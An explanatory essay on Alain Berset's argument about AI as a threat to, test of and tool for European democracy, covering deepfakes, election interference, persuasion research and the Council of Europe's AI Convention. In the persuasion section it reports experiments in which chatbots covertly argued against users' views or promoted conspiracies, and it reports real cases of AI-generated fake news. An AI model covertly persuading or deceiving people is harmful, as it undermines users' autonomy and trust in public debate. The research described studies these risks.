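# Alain Berset on AI as a threat to democracy and a tool for it

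## Berset's office and the outline of his case

Alain Berset is a Swiss politician who has been Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg, since September 2024. In that post he has made artificial intelligence (AI) part of a wider argument about the health of European democracy. He argues that AI can damage elections, public debate and trust, that the response to it will show whether law can still restrain power, and that democracies can also use the technology for their own benefit. He aims to turn these views into policy through the New Democratic Pact for Europe (the Pact), a proposed programme of democratic renewal. The Council of Europe is consulting on the Pact through 2026, and outcomes are due in 2027.

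### The Council of Europe and its Secretary General

People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union, whose leaders meet in the similarly named European Council. Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949. It now covers nearly the whole continent, including all 27 EU members and countries outside the EU such as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Ukraine and Switzerland. It expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly inside its member states. It works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them.

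The most important of these is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which every member must accept. The European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints under it, and its judgments bind the states concerned. Otherwise, governments hold the power. Each has a seat on the Committee of Ministers, which takes the organisation's binding decisions and adopts the text of new treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, debates, makes recommendations and elects the Secretary General for a five-year term.

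The Secretary General therefore has little more than a platform and a staff. He can propose a treaty, publish reports on the state of democracy, and bring together ministers, experts and companies. Under Article 52 of the Convention he can also require a member state to explain how its law puts the Convention into effect, which is about the strongest power the office has. He can't legislate, order a platform to take down a video or commit a government to anything, so when Berset calls for rules on AI, he is appealing to the people who would have to make them.

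Berset joined the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, in 2012 and ran the interior ministry, which covers health and social insurance, until the end of 2023. He held the Swiss presidency, which rotates among the seven members each year, in 2018 and 2023. The Parliamentary Assembly elected him Secretary General in June 2024, and his term began that September.

During his second term as Swiss president, Berset insisted that "Swiss weapons must not be used in wars" and asked where Europe would stand "in five, ten or 30 years", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president defends neutrality and stresses human rights*. Weapons and long-term thinking are both central to what he now argues from Strasbourg.

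### Democratic security

Berset's argument centres on democratic security, the idea that Europe's security depends on trusted, accountable institutions as well as on armed force. In a lecture at the Diplomatic Academy of Vienna on 30 October 2025, he traced the term to the Council of Europe's first summit, held in the same city in October 1993, when leaders pictured the continent becoming one vast area of democratic security. He said they thought of it "as a destination — not yet as a daily defence".

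Council of Europe leaders held their fourth summit in Reykjavik in May 2023, fifteen months into Russia's full-scale war. They set up a register of the damage done to Ukraine and adopted principles for democracy covering elections, courts, corruption and free expression. Berset represented Switzerland as its president. His own version of democratic security, which he called "Democratic Security 2.0" in Vienna, treats elections and courts as part of Europe's defences and drops the old division between "hard" security (armies) and "soft" security (everything else).

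On the day of the Vienna lecture, Berset also addressed the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum that includes the United States and Russia. He defined real security there as "resilient institutions people can trust", equality before the law, and enough stability for democracy to grow. He then added migration, cybersecurity, terrorism and human trafficking. The concept is so broad that a government could fit almost any policy under it, including policies that shrink the freedoms it is supposed to protect. Berset seems aware of this danger. In Swissinfo's *Ex-Swiss minister Berset defends young people's right to demonstrate*, from October 2026, he warned against accepting fewer freedoms for the sake of what "we think is a secure democracy".

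His sharpest use of the idea is a warning about rearmament. Citing 800 billion euros in planned defence spending, he told the Vienna audience that in five or ten years Europe "could be stronger militarily, but weaker democratically". He asked how an extremist group would use the weapons, and against whom, if it then came to power in one of these heavily armed states. He said the question keeps him up at night.

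Berset has since repeated his fear that democracy is not keeping pace with rearmament. He told a Strasbourg conference on 29 June 2026 that the Council of Europe's member states spend more than half a trillion euros a year on defence, according to the Council's account, *Alain Berset*. This yearly total isn't directly comparable with the planned sum he gave in Vienna. In a Zurich speech in mid-September 2026, he argued more bluntly that governments come and go while tanks and missiles stay, and that almost nobody asks who will inherit them, according to Euractiv's *Conseil de l'Europe : les armes européennes pourraient finir entre les mains*. He raised the fear again at the end of October in *Berset wurde mit 3 kleinen Kindern Bundesrat*, an interview with Bernet and Spörri (2026) for the Swiss news site Watson.

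Berset told the Zurich audience that rearmament was necessary, given a more aggressive Russia and an American retreat, and that pretending otherwise would be comfortable but dishonest. He objects that Europe makes decisions about its security separately from decisions about its values.

The inheritance argument holds without AI, since an extremist party could win an election on housing costs and still end up with the missiles. AI is part of the explanation for why democracies might weaken. The Vienna lecture describes a society divided by polarisation and extremism and attributes the division to social media, AI and disinformation, which is the causal claim that needs evidence.

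### Disinformation, foreign manipulation and deepfakes

Three terms recur whenever Berset talks about AI and public debate, and he tends to run them together. They answer different questions.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Someone who forwards a false story in good faith is spreading misinformation. Foreign information manipulation and interference is deceptive, coordinated conduct by or for a foreign state to influence another country's public debate or decisions. The content may even be true. A foreign agency that uses thousands of fake accounts to push a genuine scandal is still manipulating the debate. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that passes for a recording of something real. A clip can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive, as when a comedian clones a minister's voice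 for a joke and listeners believe it.

The three categories can overlap completely, as when a foreign intelligence service releases a forged recording of a candidate two days before a vote. But they often occur separately, as examples from the Vienna lecture show. Berset said coordinated fake news had flooded elections in Moldova and Czechia, and that Czech output had risen to five thousand articles a month since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This claim is about disinformation. People were producing fake articles long before chatbots, and the number alone doesn't establish that AI wrote any of them or that a foreign state paid for them.

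His other example was TikTok videos of Hitler's speeches, with the voice recreated by AI and captions such as "What if he had won?". These videos are propaganda, but fact-checking wouldn't counter them. A viewer who knows that the voice is synthetic isn't mistaking it for a real recording, and the caption contains no factual claim to correct.

Each problem calls for a different policy remedy. A label on AI-generated content might help with the deepfake but would do nothing about the fake accounts. Sanctions on a foreign agency would not stop someone spreading lies in their own country.

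### Threat, test and tool

Berset doesn't number his claims about AI, but three run through the speeches, and each leans on the others.

Berset made his case that AI is a threat to democracy most fully in May 2025 at EuroDIG, an annual European forum on internet governance. In the transcript of the session, Digital Watch's *Opening* (2025), he lists algorithms that "reward outrage over truth", cyberattacks on schools, parliaments and hospitals, and the risk that AI will repeat and amplify old injustices such as sexism and racism. His main example of digital power without checks is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in 150 countries in May 2017 and shut down hospitals, but WannaCry did not depend on AI. Berset often blurs the line between AI and digital technology in general in this way, so readers have to check which of the two each example supports.

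Berset also treats AI as a test of institutions because, as he said in his EuroDIG speech, these harms are "the result of design choices" rather than accidents. If he is right, the systems could have been designed differently, and a law could require that. He asked for human rights built into the technology, openness about how platforms promote or silence content, labels on AI-generated material, and a public that knows how to question what it sees.

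Berset worries about the pace of AI development. He told the same audience about a dinner at the Élysée Palace in February 2025 where someone asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, where AI would be in five years. Altman replied that he had no idea, and that five years was an eternity. Treaties routinely take that long to negotiate and ratify. By the June 2026 conference, Berset had widened the point well beyond AI, saying that the real question was whether security "rests on force or on law".

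The third claim is that AI is a tool. At the United Nations (UN) in New York in September 2025, Berset said, "If technology can spread lies, it can also detect them." He added that if criminals can use it, the police can use it against them. His condition was that builders must ground the technology in rights and trust, and he named the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on artificial intelligence, as one means of doing so.

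AI's capacity for harm is weaker evidence of its capacity for good than it seems. Knowing that a technology *can* detect lies doesn't tell us how often it will, and detection is harder than forgery because a forger needs only one clip to get through, while a detector has to catch nearly all of them quickly without flagging genuine footage. Berset's argument still needs the claim that AI can be a tool for democracy, since without it he would have only prohibitions to offer, but the claim needs examples of systems that actually help.

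### Whose words they are

Some forms of statement by a Secretary General are better evidence of what he thinks than others. Berset's published speeches carry the note "check against delivery", so the prepared text may differ from what he said. Officials at this level also rarely write alone. A speech is good evidence of what he will stand behind in public, and repetition across many speeches is better evidence.

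It is unreliable on points of fact. In the New York speech, Berset says Alan Turing was in Cambridge in 1950 when he asked whether machines can think, but Turing was working in Manchester. He also places Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in the winter after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about nine months too late. Transcripts add other errors. In Digital Watch's transcript of his remarks to EuroDIG, he says "this information is undermining elections", where he surely said "disinformation".

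A signed article, such as Berset's essay *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, is a more reliable guide to his reasoning, because an author approves the final text and has room to argue. Interviews are less scripted, though editors cut and translate them. The annual reports under his name are mostly written by staff, so the foreword can be read as his own view and the findings as the organisation's. The texts that the Committee of Ministers adopts state the position of governments, which may differ from his.

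### How the emphasis moved, 2024 to 2026

Berset first spoke about AI as Secretary General within days of taking office, at the UN in September 2024. His subject was digital equality. He said in the Council of Europe's *Secretary General at the United Nations General Assembly* (2024) that obstacles to it can threaten individual rights and lead to "cracks in the rule of law". He argued that the answers had to be multilateral and have legal force, and he gave the AI Convention as the newest example, without mentioning hostile states in that passage.

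Berset's tone became darker in 2025. At EuroDIG in May he described two paths, one where technology protects and connects people and another where it divides and exploits them, and he repeated the image in New York in September. In Vienna that October he made AI part of his argument about security and raised the idea of a convention against disinformation and foreign interference.

At Davos the following January, Berset (2026, *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*) recalled that many people had believed a year earlier that Europe could lead on regulating AI while the United States and China led on building it, and that the two could coexist. "Rupture" became a favourite word, and the Council of Europe's annual forum on 2 and 3 November 2026 was titled "Rupture or renewal? Democratic security for the future" (Council of Europe, *World Forum for Democracy*).

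By that autumn AI usually appeared as one item in a list. In *Alain Berset*, Blick's site promoted a September podcast by Werly (2026) with the line "We can no longer ignore the interference" (in translation). On Swiss radio on 28 October, Berset explained why young people were protesting across Europe. He named war, the climate crisis, the pandemic and AI, which he described with some distance as the thing that people say will destroy us. Together, he said, such threats destroy young people's prospects and undermine confidence in democratic systems. On this account, AI can also cause distrust by making people fear the future, even without fake videos.

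On the eve of the Paris Peace Forum of 11 November, Berset named three things that erode peace and stability: Russia's war, young people's lack of prospects, and "interference amplified by artificial intelligence" (Council of Europe, 2026). The next day he was due at a summit roundtable in Dublin on defending a democratic Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Alain Berset to make the case for democratic security* (2026).

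Over two years, Berset went from presenting AI as a subject that needed its own treaty to presenting it as something that makes hostile interference worse. The venues probably explain some of this change, since a speaker is more likely to discuss equality at a UN meeting on the digital divide and Russia at a peace forum. His two Vienna addresses, given on the same day in October 2025, show how much the audience can matter. He told the academy that AI was driving social division, and told the OSCE's diplomats that AI, like climate change, adds "more uncertainty". But he partly chooses his venues, and by late 2026 he was mostly choosing to talk about security.

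## How Berset says AI damages elections and public debate

Berset has never set out in one place how AI gets from a fake video to a weaker democracy. His speech at Davos in January 2026 comes closest, and the annual report issued under his name that May, the Council of Europe's *The New Democratic Pact for Europe in Times of Rupture* (2026), supplies some of the missing steps. Together they give roughly this argument:

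1. AI makes convincing falsehood cheap, and fakes spread faster than anyone can check them.
2. People who know this begin to doubt true reports as well as false ones.
3. They also hand over their judgement, both to AI tools and to platforms that reward outrage.
4. Hostile actors exploit all of this, above all at elections.
5. So AI's effect on public debate is a matter of security.

The conclusion depends heavily on hostile actors being involved. Without them, a country would have a problem with its media and schools, and it would be odd to discuss that problem alongside missiles.

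### The examples from Davos

Berset took his Davos examples from the news of the previous few weeks. AI-generated videos appeared to show Venezuelans celebrating events that never happened. Fake images from Greenland, which Donald Trump wanted for the United States, showed children waving American flags. Both examples of invented public enthusiasm support his claim that AI makes falsehoods easy to produce. They are weaker evidence that fact-checking can't keep up with them. Berset could tell his audience by 20 January that "none of it was real", so somebody had checked, though perhaps too late for many who saw the fakes.

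Berset cited Iran to support his claim about doubt. The protests, the anger and the repression there were all real, he said, "and yet, almost immediately, facts are questioned". Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a government can dismiss genuine footage of its own violence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit to the guilty the "liar's dividend". Berset offered no evidence that AI caused the doubt about Iran, and governments were calling inconvenient pictures staged long before computers could fake them.

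He also condemned AI tools that digitally undress women and children. Such images harm their victims even if every viewer knows they are fake, so this example doesn't fit the argument about truth. It fits better with a point Council of Europe staff make in the May report, that disinformation and hate aimed at women and girls drive them out of public debate. Their absence harms democracy even if no one has been deceived.

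Berset said that "entire populations" were beginning to outsource their judgement, and he cited "rage bait", Oxford's word of the year for 2025, as a sign of what platforms reward. He had been more specific the previous June when, according to Leblanc in *Hate speech is a challenge to democracy itself*, he described hate as "monetised, weaponised, and optimised" and repeated the demands on platforms that he had made at EuroDIG. However, asking a chatbot what to think is quite different from scrolling through a feed. Feeds use machine learning to choose what people see, but they were doing so years before chatbots could write an essay.

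### Romania and Moldova

The most dramatic case available to Berset is Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist few had expected to do well, came first in the opening round on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after intelligence reports of Russian involvement in a propaganda campaign in his favour, according to Armangau in *European Commission unveils its big plan to save democracy*.

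The Romanian authorities described several kinds of misconduct, and their allegations about AI were the least specific. Even a perfect ban on deepfakes would probably have left most of the campaign they described intact. Intelligence documents that the president declassified two days before the ruling described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also said that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, although the candidate had declared no campaign spending. Officials also complained about how TikTok ranked his videos, which reached more people because TikTok had not marked them as election material. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of "artificial intelligence", alongside other digital technologies and undeclared funding, but didn't point to a particular deepfake or AI-written text.

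Berset's article about Romania, *Democracy is Europe's first line of defence*, appeared in May 2025, just after the centrist Nicușor Dan won the repeat election. Berset wrote that military aid to Ukraine, the territorial integrity of neighbouring countries and a possible turn towards Washington had been at stake. He never mentions AI, and the closest he comes is writing that Europe "cannot surrender the public sphere to algorithms". He gives at least as much weight to the decline of traditional parties and to a politics defined by what it opposes as to algorithms. His example of a lie is a German far-right candidate's claim that Hitler was a communist, which did not require AI.

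The article gives two figures: 76% of young Europeans say they encountered disinformation in the past week, and 42% rely on social media as their main source of news. The first is hard to interpret because it counts what young people took to be disinformation, which could include true stories they distrusted. It may therefore measure suspicion as much as exposure.

Berset also gave an early version of his warning about curbing freedoms to protect democracy. He wanted courts to judge Germany and Romania by the same standard as Georgia and Hungary. He didn't apply that standard to the annulment, though cancelling a vote is about the most drastic step a democracy can take to protect itself.

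AI's role was clearer in Moldova. Armangau reports that before the September 2025 parliamentary election, AI-driven bots flooded comment sections with posts mocking the EU and the governing pro-European party, work that would otherwise have needed many paid writers. The party kept its majority, but the bots may still have affected the vote. Nobody knows what the result would have been without them, and for the same reason nobody can say how many votes the TikTok campaign won for Georgescu.

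### How far AI can change minds

Elections can't be rerun without AI, so the best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments, where AI has been very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

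AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Given Berset's concerns, the most worrying result is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants' sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to whether the claims were false.

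In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But later corrections reversed the harm, and telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This fits Berset's view that such harms come from design choices.

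The effects of a conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All of these participants had agreed to talk, which most voters don't do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage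 point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is about the closest anyone has come to testing Berset's worry that people who rely on machines will absorb the machines' politics, and the result is reassuring. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. However, the effect may be small partly because people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, and the result may not apply to someone who asks one outright how to vote. A one-point effect would also matter in a close election if it carried over to votes, which the experiment didn't measure.

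The Oxford researcher Felix Simon thinks the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, a useful but modest saving on the $100 for traditional methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that despite the laboratory results, there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world.

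The experiments make it hard to argue that AI is already talking large numbers of voters out of their views. But they don't refute the Davos examples, because a fake crowd in Caracas doesn't rely on argument. Viewers take it in within seconds, and if it influences them, it does so by changing what they think others believe.

### Who uses AI in campaigns

Ordinary candidates in the United States are using AI more and more. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) gathered text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025 and ran AI detectors on them. Detectors make mistakes, so the levels are estimates, but detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content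 did not produce measurably less than candidates elsewhere, perhaps because those laws target deception and much campaign material is routine copy.

Hungary's election of April 2026 came closer to what Berset fears, though the threat was largely domestic. Shortly before the vote, Lee and Roache (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts posting AI videos to discredit Péter Magyar, the main challenger to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The videos had about 10 million views. The Budapest institute Political Capital (2026) found that AI videos could reach large audiences without paid advertising. Groups with known links to Russia were also active but had limited reach compared with domestic actors, according to *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that studies disinformation.

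Publishing large amounts of content online is cheap, but it doesn't necessarily convince anyone. Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost the election, and Political Capital found afterwards that it had published two to three times as much as its rival on some platforms but attracted less engagement. Fidesz had campaigned on the danger of war, yet the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

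Foreign states do use these tools. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had caught Iranian operatives using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracies, but that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. That is good evidence for Berset's claim that forgery is advancing faster than checking, at least for voters who would ask a chatbot to check.

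The mixture of foreign and domestic users complicates his conclusion. Treating Iranian fabrications as a security matter makes sense. But when a governing party floods the debate, the state's security services answer to the offender, and calling this a security problem could give them a role in the campaign. In those cases, responding falls to courts, election authorities and journalists.

### Falling literacy and outsourced judgement

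At Davos, Berset mentioned children using AI for homework and then claimed that "literacy and critical thinking decline". Council of Europe staff make a stronger claim in the May report, writing that literacy scores "are plummeting as children use artificial intelligence to do their homework".

The obvious check is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). When Berset spoke, and when the report came out, the newest PISA results were from 2022, and almost all the pupils had taken those tests before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The average reading score across OECD countries had already fallen from 493 in 2015 to 476 in 2022, according to the education magazine Tes. The OECD describes the 2022 fall in performance as "unprecedented" and notes that scores in many countries were weakening even before the pandemic.

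The 2025 results, published in September 2026, give Berset more support. The OECD (2026) announced that average reading scores had fallen by 28 points in ten years, about a year and a half of learning, to the lowest on record. Roughly half of that fall, and possibly more, came before chatbots, though the split is approximate because the group of countries in the average changes a little between rounds. The rest came in the three years when pupils started using chatbots. The OECD calls the recent drop particularly steep and says it extends to evaluating information and making connections across sources, which are the skills Berset is worried about.

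By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Pupils who used AI for particular schoolwork tasks, such as summarising or drafting, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, a gap of roughly a year's schooling. But pupils who used AI weekly for general purposes did about as well as non-users. Pupils who already find writing hard have more reason to let a chatbot draft their essays, so it's unclear from the gap whether using AI lowered scores or weaker pupils were more likely to use it.

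Schleicher, the OECD's education director, writes in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that the data "do not give us the answer" about the cause. He lists three likely causes, none of them chatbots: screens displacing deeper reading, fewer young people reading for pleasure, and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic.

"Plummeting" is fair, at least for reading, but AI didn't start the decline, though it may well be making it worse now. Berset's larger argument could still hold, since people who read less carefully are presumably easier to mislead, whatever the reason. But the remedy would be different, because keeping chatbots out of homework wouldn't bring back the reading that pupils had given up before chatbots existed.

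### Whether the alarm does harm of its own

Berset told his Davos audience that the challenge today "is knowing what to believe". The May report makes the stronger claim that online fakes make it "almost impossible to distinguish truth from lies". Anyone who believes that has a good reason to distrust genuine footage too, so the warning could spread the doubt it describes.

Experimental evidence supports this objection. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot manipulated videos, and instead made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will start doubting what is real as well as falling for fakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections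 and the media generally than to change how voters see a particular candidate. It's hard to tell how much of that erosion comes from the fakes and how much from the talk about them.

The best reply is that specific warnings can work where general ones backfire. In the British experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Telling them beforehand that it was meant to persuade them reduced its effect. A brief lesson in how AI works can also offer some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). But the content of the warning matters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

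This reply is limited, because resisting a chatbot isn't the same as continuing to believe a true report. It supports telling people that a particular chatbot has an agenda or that a particular video is false, but not that truth and lies have become almost indistinguishable. Berset did better at Davos when he simply said that the protests in Iran were real and the flag-waving children in Greenland were not.

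## AI as a test of human rights and the rule of law

Near the end of his Davos speech, Berset warned, "If states do not shape AI, AI will shape states." The warning rests on the legal claim that Europeans' existing rights to privacy, a fair trial, free speech and peaceful protest bind a government whatever tools its officials use. Police who need a good reason to have an officer follow someone need an equally good reason to track that person by camera. On this view, AI creates little need for new rights, but existing rights are hard to enforce when software takes part in a decision and nobody outside can see how.

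### The race to the bottom

Berset told the same audience that he feared "a race to the bottom", in which governments see safeguards as "friction" and compete by lowering their standards, though he wasn't saying regulation was collapsing. The pattern is familiar from arguments about tax and labour law. Companies can move their investment to the country with the lightest rules, so each government loosens its own rules to keep them, and people everywhere end up with less protection than any government intended.

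He alluded to two recent events. The debate over "simplification" concerned the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. It would postpone the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and policing, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. His remark that people who helped shape Europe's rules were "facing sanctions" almost certainly referred to visa bans the US State Department announced on 23 December 2025. The bans applied to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. American officials accused the five of pushing US platforms to censor Americans. Their complaint was about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, far more than about AI, though Breton had worked on both that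 law and the AI Act.

Neither event fits the idea of a race very well. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and waiting for those isn't the same as lowering regulatory standards, although it also promoted the package as good for competitiveness. With the visa bans, one government was punishing people for another's laws rather than competing with it. A treaty can stop states from undercutting one another, but it offers little protection against a powerful state that objects to the regulation itself. The United States had signed the AI Convention, Berset's main answer to the race, fifteen months before it announced the bans.

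Strict standards can also spread beyond the places that set them. Companies that want to sell in the EU often follow its rules everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", and European data protection law spread partly in this way. But the effect depends on the EU keeping its rules, and Berset worried that it might not.

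### The TIME essay

Berset returned to the subject in *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, which TIME published on 6 July 2026. He calls the rise of AI "a test of democratic security", argues that laws "cannot apply only to the AI we know today" and must protect people "whatever the technology", and warns that a world unable to agree on rules "will hand AI to those who answer to no one". The Council of Europe later reprinted these three passages in a leaflet on the AI Convention.

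That last phrase shows whom Berset fears. People and institutions are accountable for what they do or fail to do, so "AI will shape states" seems to be mainly a claim about whoever controls the AI.

Berset's demand for laws that outlast today's technology explains why the AI Convention is so general. A treaty about chatbots would have looked dated before many parliaments had voted on it. But an official can't decide whether to buy a particular piece of software from a duty to respect human dignity alone, so a general treaty needs more detailed guidance alongside it.

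### What the AI Convention asks of states

A state that joins the AI Convention must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life cycle are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The life cycle runs from design and the choice of data through testing and use to retirement. The convention covers all of these stages because, as Berset said at Davos, "risks are often built in early". For example, a hiring tool trained on biased decisions is already biased when an employer starts using it.

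The treaty sets out principles including privacy, equality, transparency, accountability and reliability. Its provisions on remedies are more concrete. If a system could significantly affect someone's rights, the state must ensure there are records of how it works and how officials used it. Affected people must be able to get enough of this information to contest a decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Each state must also give one or more independent bodies the powers and money to oversee compliance.

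The treaty requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it bans none itself, unlike the EU AI Act, which prohibits several practices.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's risk assessment method, is meant to supply the detail. The organisers of a Council of Europe session in Geneva described the gap neatly in ITU's *Making AI Safe in the Real World* (2026), published by the UN's telecommunications agency. They asked what a health ministry should do "on Monday morning" when it is buying an AI system to help decide which patients need care first. Under HUDERIA, it would work through four steps:

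1. Officials study the context: what the system will do, what data it learned from and whom it could affect. They might find that old hospital records understate how ill some groups of patients were. If the risks look minor, they can stop here.
2. They consult the people affected, in this case patients and nurses, who may know of problems that the supplier doesn't.
3. They rate each possible harm by how serious it would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is.
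4. They plan how to avoid or reduce each harm, and how people can get redress if it happens anyway.

They then repeat the exercise as the system or its use changes. HUDERIA is guidance, so a state can join the treaty and use a different method. Its weakness is that the authority assessing a system will often be the one that wants to buy it. A health ministry may well be honest about how a system affects patients, but it is harder to expect the same honesty from a police force assessing its own cameras.

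### Surveillance as the hard case

Berset says surprisingly little about surveillance, given that his test is whether law can restrain power. He did not mention it in the Davos speech or at EuroDIG. In New York he mentioned using technology against crime, but not what happens when the police misuse it.

The AI chapter of the May 2026 report covers surveillance only briefly. In one sentence, Council of Europe staff list "advanced surveillance tools", along with digital platforms and smart networks, as things that can improve participation, administration and learning, then warn that the same technologies create "new and profound threats to fundamental rights". They don't explain how a surveillance tool would help anyone participate. Elsewhere they refer readers to work on surveillance by the Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent office within the organisation.

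The omission matters because it is easier for a government to act against disinformation from a foreign troll farm than to restrain its own police when they use AI to watch the public.

The European Court of Human Rights has already dealt with such a case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

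Glukhin said that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the metro's cameras. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law didn't require the police to record such searches or tell him about them. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, the Court accepted his account anyway. The government had neither clearly denied it nor explained how else officers had identified him so fast.

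The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. His offence was minor and his protest had endangered nobody, so nothing justified such an intrusive technology. They added that its use could deter other people from protesting. They did not rule out police using facial recognition against serious crime, but said that a state needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live facial recognition.

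The judgment is strong evidence for Berset's claim that old rights can bind new technology, because the judges applied a 1950 treaty to live facial recognition without anyone amending it. But the ruling came almost four years after the arrest. By then, the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the Court's new judgments.

The problem extends beyond Russia. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law, aimed at Pride marches, that lets police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. After *Glukhin*, a fined marcher would have a good case at the European Court of Human Rights, but the law could deter people from marching long before any judge ruled on it.

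### What the treaty adds, and its exceptions

Glukhin lacked records showing that a search had taken place. The AI Convention's documentation rules would help someone in his position show this, and an oversight body could investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. The police would also have had to assess the risk to protesters before using the system. These safeguards are valuable, and they are the main thing the treaty adds for a country already under the Strasbourg court.

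A government can avoid much of the AI Convention, however, because states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international human rights law, including the right to privacy, but they are exempt from the treaty's new requirements for assessment, documentation and oversight. The treaty also doesn't define national security. The officers who found Glukhin's pictures belonged to a unit that fights extremism, which a government could easily describe as security work.

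Within the Council of Europe, the Court limits the harm from the exemption because it doesn't simply accept a government's appeal to national security. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it ruled against Britain because its mass interception of communications lacked sufficient safeguards. Canada, Japan and the United States have also signed the AI Convention, but their residents can't take their own governments to the Court. The exemption therefore does the most harm in these countries, where the treaty could have added the most protection.

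The treaty does not cover national defence. The negotiators had little choice, since the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work. The gap is still awkward for Berset, who keeps asking who will inherit Europe's new weapons, because the Council's AI treaty does not apply to the AI in them.

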